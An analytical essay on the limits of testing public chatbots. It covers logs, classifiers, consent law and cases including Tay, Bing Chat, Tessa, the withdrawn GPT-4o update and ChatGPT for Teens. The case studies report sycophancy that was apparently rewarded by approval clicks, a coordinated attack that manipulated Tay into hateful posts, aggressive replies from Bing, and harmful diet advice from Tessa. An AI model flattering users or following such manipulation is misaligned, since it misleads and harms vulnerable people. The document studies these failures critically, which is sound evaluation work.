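The developer of a public system may have millions of logged conversations, but each log ends when the user stops typing. If GOV.UK Chat gives someone wrong advice about tax, the consequences may not appear until after the government has deleted the conversation. It keeps the chatbot's logs for 12 months, but a self-employed person who asks in May 2026 about income for the current tax year has until January 2028 to file the online return.

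A correct answer can also mislead people. *Government launches AI chatbot*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes asking GOV.UK Chat whether people start to pay tax when they earn £12,570 a year. The chatbot said they don't, which is correct because tax starts just above that amount. A user might still misunderstand when deductions will begin to appear in their pay. A reviewer would mark the answer as accurate, and only a conversation with the user would reveal the misunderstanding.

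Logs also contain little about people who leave. If a user asks one question and never returns, they may have got what they needed, given up, or phoned a helpline. As with drop-outs from a trial, these unknown outcomes leave a wide range of possible results. If 400 of 1,000 users never come back and 90% of the other 600 are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. A developer can narrow this range by contacting a random sample of those who left, although some won't answer.

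Automatic classifiers leave another gap, because they flag only the kinds of failure they were built to recognise. A classifier for violence and self-harm would miss the advice to a frail person about repairing a ceiling light. If staff read only flagged conversations, they may never discover this fault, however many conversations the system has, so they also need to read a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged conversations and found no serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures among unflagged conversations would still be 1%. In a service with a million conversations a month, that could mean up to 10,000 undiscovered failures each month.

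The lack of a comparison group is the hardest gap to fill, but a gradual release can provide one with little extra effort. A developer with a waiting list can admit people in random order and compare those already admitted with those still waiting.

An evaluation of GOV.UK Chat could compare how many people with access to the chatbot and how many on the waiting list phone a government helpline within a month. If 10% of people on the waiting list phone and the chatbot reduces this to 8%, the team would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The web pilot had more than 10,000 users, so a comparison of this size was feasible. Detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 people in each group.

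### Estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from conversation logs that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

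A panel or trial could not have produced these estimates of how common such conversations are, because the users who have them are too rare to count in a small group. A developer can see from the estimates that it must test such conversations thoroughly, even though they are a tiny share of use.

These figures estimate distress among users, not how often ChatGPT fails. The 0.15% includes any suicidal person who gets a careful reply and calls a crisis line. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company chose those conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of how many people got a bad reply.

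The estimates are also very sensitive to classifier errors. Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, for signs of psychosis or mania. If it finds every real case but also wrongly flags one user in 2,000, only about 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people, show the signs. If it instead misses half of the real cases and makes no false alarms, the true number is 1.12 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

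Without a comparison group, even perfectly accurate figures couldn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. With so many users, some would be suicidal or psychotic in any week even if the product didn't exist. People in distress may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot at night, when other people are asleep.

### Consent and the rules for real-world tests

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, members of the public who open an app may not know that they are taking part in research, so developers have to decide what to tell users and what to ask of them. Agreeing to let a company analyse a conversation is different from agreeing to receive an experimental version of the product.

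Ash's users had opted in to providing the data that Zhu and colleagues analysed, and an independent ethics board exempted the study from full review. Knowing that the chatbot may behave differently from one week to the next would also matter to someone in a mental-health crisis. The developer can tell users that it compares versions without revealing which one they have, so this disclosure need not spoil the test. Users' consent also doesn't cover people who never use the system, such as a relative whose illness a user describes.

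Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets rules for testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems concerned a different chapter and did not change this date.

Before such a test, the developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. No reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out. The developer must register the test, and qualified people must oversee it. It may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. If a serious incident occurs, the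 developer must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the test.

The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is easy with software that scores job applications, because a person can cancel the score. It is harder to apply to a conversation, because nobody can make a user forget bad advice or undo actions the user took because of it. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is probably to quickly send affected users a correction, so the developer needs a way to reach them.

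Article 60 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so most chatbots fall outside it. A chatbot that assesses a particular person's eligibility for a benefit on behalf of a public authority would be covered, but one that only explains the rules normally would not. Medical devices have their own rules for clinical studies.

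Utah suspends particular rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must do this jointly with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the acne pilot, the state waived its requirement that a licensed professional prescribe the medicine. The arrangement lasts 12 months and is not an approval of the technology, according to the office's agreement with the other parties, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). HealthDay reports that the state could renew it for two more years.

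Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. To bring a claim, a patient would need to know that software chose the treatment. HealthDay reports that every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, so the company should make the software's role clear in the app and on the prescription.

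## Failures that appeared after testing

Some of the best-known chatbot failures happened after the developer had tested the product with people. In most cases, the developer later explained what it had tested and what it had missed. These explanations are useful but not neutral, since a company apologising for a product has a reason to describe its tests as thorough and the fault as hard to foresee.

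### Tay and the coordinated attack

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in filters, stress-tested Tay and run extensive studies with varied groups of users.

Within 24 hours of Tay's release, some members of the public had coordinated an attack that got the chatbot to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The posts were public, so nobody had to search the logs to find the fault. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

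User studies are a poor way to find such a weakness. Participants usually want to help, and the few who might use a chatbot to harm its developer may well hold back while researchers are watching. Participants also tend to work alone, whereas Twitter users could share what worked and recruit others.

Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people used in China. That was far more use than any trial could provide, but it involved a different system, language and public. It gave Microsoft little warning of what American Twitter users would do with Tay.

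### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft released its next famous chatbot more gradually. In February 2023, it added a chat function to its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) reports that the company had worked with the model for months before GPT-4's public release that March. Dozens of Microsoft's security and responsible-AI experts also tested the chatbot before any outsider used it. The company then opened a limited preview to learn from early users, according to its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton.

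After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of the ratings of the AI's answers were thumbs up. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers had not intended. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes some replies as aggressive or stuck in loops. Microsoft thought long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

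The company had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, and a few did so for two hours. This may explain why its testers missed or underestimated the problem, because someone testing a search tool would naturally ask a question, check the sources and move on.

Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, with at most 50 turns a day. A later post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, says that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between precise and creative replies. The limit kept users out of the long conversations in which the model behaved badly, but it did not fix the model.

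A test that reflects ordinary use can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose 1% of conversations are very long and one in 20 of those goes wrong. A test with 600 ordinary conversations would include about six very long ones and have only a 26% chance of revealing the fault, while a million public conversations would produce about 500 failures. The chance would rise to 95% if 30 panel members each held two very long conversations on purpose, but the developer would have to think of varying the length.

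Staged release also partly worked for Bing, because the preview revealed a fault that internal testing had not prevented, and Microsoft responded while access was still limited. But the preview already had users in more than 169 countries, and Windows Central reports that millions of people had signed up to try it. A smaller group encouraged to chat for as long as it liked might have found the fault while exposing fewer people to it. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how its red teaming GPT 4 and other AI models* mentions a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early, but gives no details, so it is unclear whether the warning concerned this problem.

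### Tessa after its upgrade

Tessa, an American chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, gave people harmful advice in 2023. An earlier randomised trial had tested a different version.

The original Tessa guided users through eight conversations about subjects such as exercise and critical comments, using replies its creators had written in advance. Seven reviewers looked for faults by reading transcripts from 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 messages, according to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months.

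The reviewers found some dangerous replies. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote, "Don't eat," and Tessa praised the user's hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, but the new reply still didn't address the plan to stop eating. Another user wrote about "hurting myself" with negative talk, and Tessa asked about suicide and then got stuck in a loop. Some changes also caused new faults. For example, after the team added a reminder in January 2020, some users couldn't stop Tessa from messaging them.

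Users sent 26,305 of the 52,129 messages on or after 10 March 2020, following many of the repairs, and the reviewers found only minor errors in those conversations. Chan and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers agreed, and they had no written threshold for what counted as a problem. Still, the check was careful for a small research team, and it reasonably supports the claim that the repairs had worked for that version.

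*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation more among women assigned to Tessa than among those on the waiting list. Their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder after six months were 2.13 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.26 to 3.59. Changes in depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. These benefits are modest but worthwhile for a program that needs no staff to run the conversations.

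In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) explains that this let Tessa compose replies instead of only using prewritten ones. The next spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) announced that it would close its telephone helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource.

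Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Its reply included resources on healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell described the conversation on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May 2023.

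Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA knew of the upgrade. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA and that it would not have approved the change.

The new feature may not have been the only change to Tessa after testing. In October 2022, NEDA passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said the advice came from prewritten text, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research, said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone also changed the script after the research.

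The chatbot's users also differed from the trial participants. The researchers had excluded people who already showed signs of an eating disorder and referred them to other help. People with eating disorders turn to NEDA, and anyone could open its chatbot. Even the original version's trial results would therefore have been weak evidence of how it would affect someone like Maxwell.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that nobody can assume a trial's results still hold after a software upgrade. They also dispute the description of the tested Tessa as rule-based, because it used AI to judge whether a message was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues do call it a hybrid, but its AI helped select replies, not write them. In the example Sharp and colleagues give, Tessa praised the "great qualities" of a user who had just expressed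 self-hatred. That reply came from a fixed script, and detecting the mood of the message was part of the fix for this failure. Tessa's later history supports their point about upgrades, which doesn't depend on this example.

Repeating the whole trial after every change would be impractical, but a much smaller test would probably have caught this fault. Maxwell found it within a few messages. Even if Tessa gave harmful diet advice in only one of every ten conversations about weight, 30 test conversations would have had a 96% chance of revealing it. Chan and colleagues had recommended continuing to review transcripts after a program is finished, because a change can introduce new problems.

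### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested the exact version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025, but it made the mistake of not measuring sycophancy, the fault that led to the withdrawal.

OpenAI's offline tests, which ran the model on prepared questions, looked good. So did a small live trial, in which the company compared versions by approval clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the new version was slightly off, mainly in tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in the hands-on tests, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

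OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the favourable numbers over the experts' unease. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to stop a model that flattered people who made ordinary requests.

The live trial may have been misleading partly because its measures resembled the ones OpenAI had used in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies, and the trial then used the same kind of clicks to help judge the result. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, even if its advice has become worse. Tuning a chatbot to a fixed panel and then testing it on the same panel creates a similar problem, but recruiting new people wouldn't fix this one. The developer needs a different measure, such as how often the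 model agrees with a false statement.

OpenAI had also tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that the combination caused the problem. Five components allow 26 combinations of two or more, so a developer can't test them all in depth, but it can at least test the final combination for every fault it already worries about.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage and began the rollback on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so many people were exposed to the faulty update even though OpenAI responded within days.

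OpenAI then decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on testers' judgements even when live comparisons looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release and to announce even subtle updates. The company had realised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Its release process was designed around older uses and had become out of date, even where the tests still worked.

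Giving expert testers more influence seems right, but this case is weak evidence that they predict failures better than users do. OpenAI does not say how often testers were uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If testers object to half of all versions, one correct warning is little evidence that they can predict failures. A developer could measure their accuracy by recording each tester's prediction before release and checking it a month later.

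Measuring the fault directly is more reliable. Slingshot AI, for example, rejected a sycophantic version of its mental-health chatbot after a 48-hour trial because it counted sycophantic messages in every round. Such counts also need to be broken down by subject, because a check based only on the average could miss a serious problem with one kind of advice. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

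### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions expert advice, tests of the model's safeguards, newly published evaluations of its replies on subjects such as self-harm, and an early evaluation of study tools. It does not describe any trial of the alerts meant to warn parents when a child may be in danger.

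In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said OpenAI should have tried such features with a smaller group first. He wanted a test of whether alerts make teenagers better off, as well as whether the system flags the right conversations.

The American non-profit Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, published its own tests in October. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers examined ChatGPT in July and early August, before the launch, and sent the same messages from the same kinds of accounts afterwards. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round.

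In the mental health part of the test, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 messages called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

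The three-point fall in replies with any resource could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be, and the changes for some topics were much larger than the average. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for messages about depression, rose from 4% to 58% for those about substance use, and fell from 88% to 77% for those about suicide and self-harm.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, so these results don't prove that the teen features caused the changes. The testers also did not measure how well they agreed when scoring replies. Because they wrote the messages to test crises, the percentages don't show how often a real teenager would get a poor reply.

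The clinical reviewers approved of many of ChatGPT's replies, including a refusal to give a minimum calorie count to someone who wanted to restrict their eating. ChatGPT also consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. The severe rating was largely based on unreliable referrals and protections that didn't work as parents would expect. Common Sense Media requires crisis detection at least 95% of the time for its most serious categories, and ChatGPT had also missed that standard before the launch.

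To check the parental alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or had an eating disorder, in conversations of under five minutes to an hour. No parent account got an alert. Longer tests, with hundreds of messages over several weeks, produced two alerts before the launch and two after it. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

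OpenAI disputes the finding that ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work. The company told Marketplace that it welcomed independent evaluation, but that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It had told Common Sense Media that alerts begin about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. Engadget reports that OpenAI also suggested a technical issue may have delayed alerts (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

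Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, before testing, the group confirmed with OpenAI that the features were fully launched.

The strength of the alert test therefore depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which Common Sense Media's assessment doesn't report. If there were six and none produced an alert, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate for such conversations would be 39%, a poor result for a safety feature. If there were only two, the bound would be 78%, and the test would be weak evidence. It is also uncertain whether alerts depend on an account's history, because accounts with a long history had necessarily been linked for longer.

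Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts because of an emergency may get no alert for the first three hours. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after Common Sense Media shared its draft. The new alerts about eating disorders also started on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement. So someone who tested "ChatGPT for Teens" in late August tested a different product from the one available in mid-September.

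OpenAI's objection about timing doesn't address several other findings. Parents can schedule hours when ChatGPT tutors a child instead of just giving answers, but a child could get around this by deleting "@study" from a message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the test. OpenAI could have found this problem by asking a few teenagers to try to get ChatGPT to do their homework. Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In some prompts they said they were 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

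A developer that tests only a model's replies will miss faults in the rest of the service. A parental alert depends on linked accounts, software that flags a conversation, an employee who reviews it and a message that reaches the parent. If each of the four steps independently worked 90% of the time, only 66% of the necessary alerts would arrive. The sensible test is to start a conversation on a child's account and time how long the warning takes to reach the parent's phone.

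Both sides have an interest in the result. OpenAI wants families to trust its product, while Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protections for children and gets more attention for a severe rating than a mild one. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*. Its testing institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, though Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence. Another group could settle much of the argument by repeating the alert test with accounts linked for at least a day.

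### Failures that nobody hears about

Cases like these are a biased sample of what happens after testing. Tay, Bing and Tessa all produced replies that people could copy into a news story. A chatbot that makes slightly more mistakes about tax each month would attract less attention, even if it harmed more people. Slow harms, such as dependence, are also less likely to be reported because they may not come from a single reply.

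Faults that testing catches are even harder to see from outside. Suppose testing in one industry catches 190 of 200 serious faults, and journalists report five of the ten that reach the public. In another industry, testing catches none of ten serious faults, and journalists again report five. The public would hear about five failures in each industry, although testing caught 95% of the faults in the first and none in the second.

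Estimating how often testing fails requires knowing how many versions passed their tests and how many of those later failed. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If the version it withdrew was one of the five, a rough estimate of the failure rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 72%. The other updates may also have had faults that nobody noticed or that OpenAI didn't consider serious enough for a rollback.

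Chan and colleagues' report on Tessa is unusual because it describes faults that reviewers found and repaired before the trial results appeared. Slingshot AI's account of its rejected version and the report on the Spanish stop-smoking chatbot are similarly useful. But developers choose whether to publish such accounts, and may prefer not to reveal how dangerous an early version was. Sharp and colleagues want teams to report software flaws as openly as researchers should report negative trial results. Until more developers do this for every version they test, published cases can show how testing fails but not how often.
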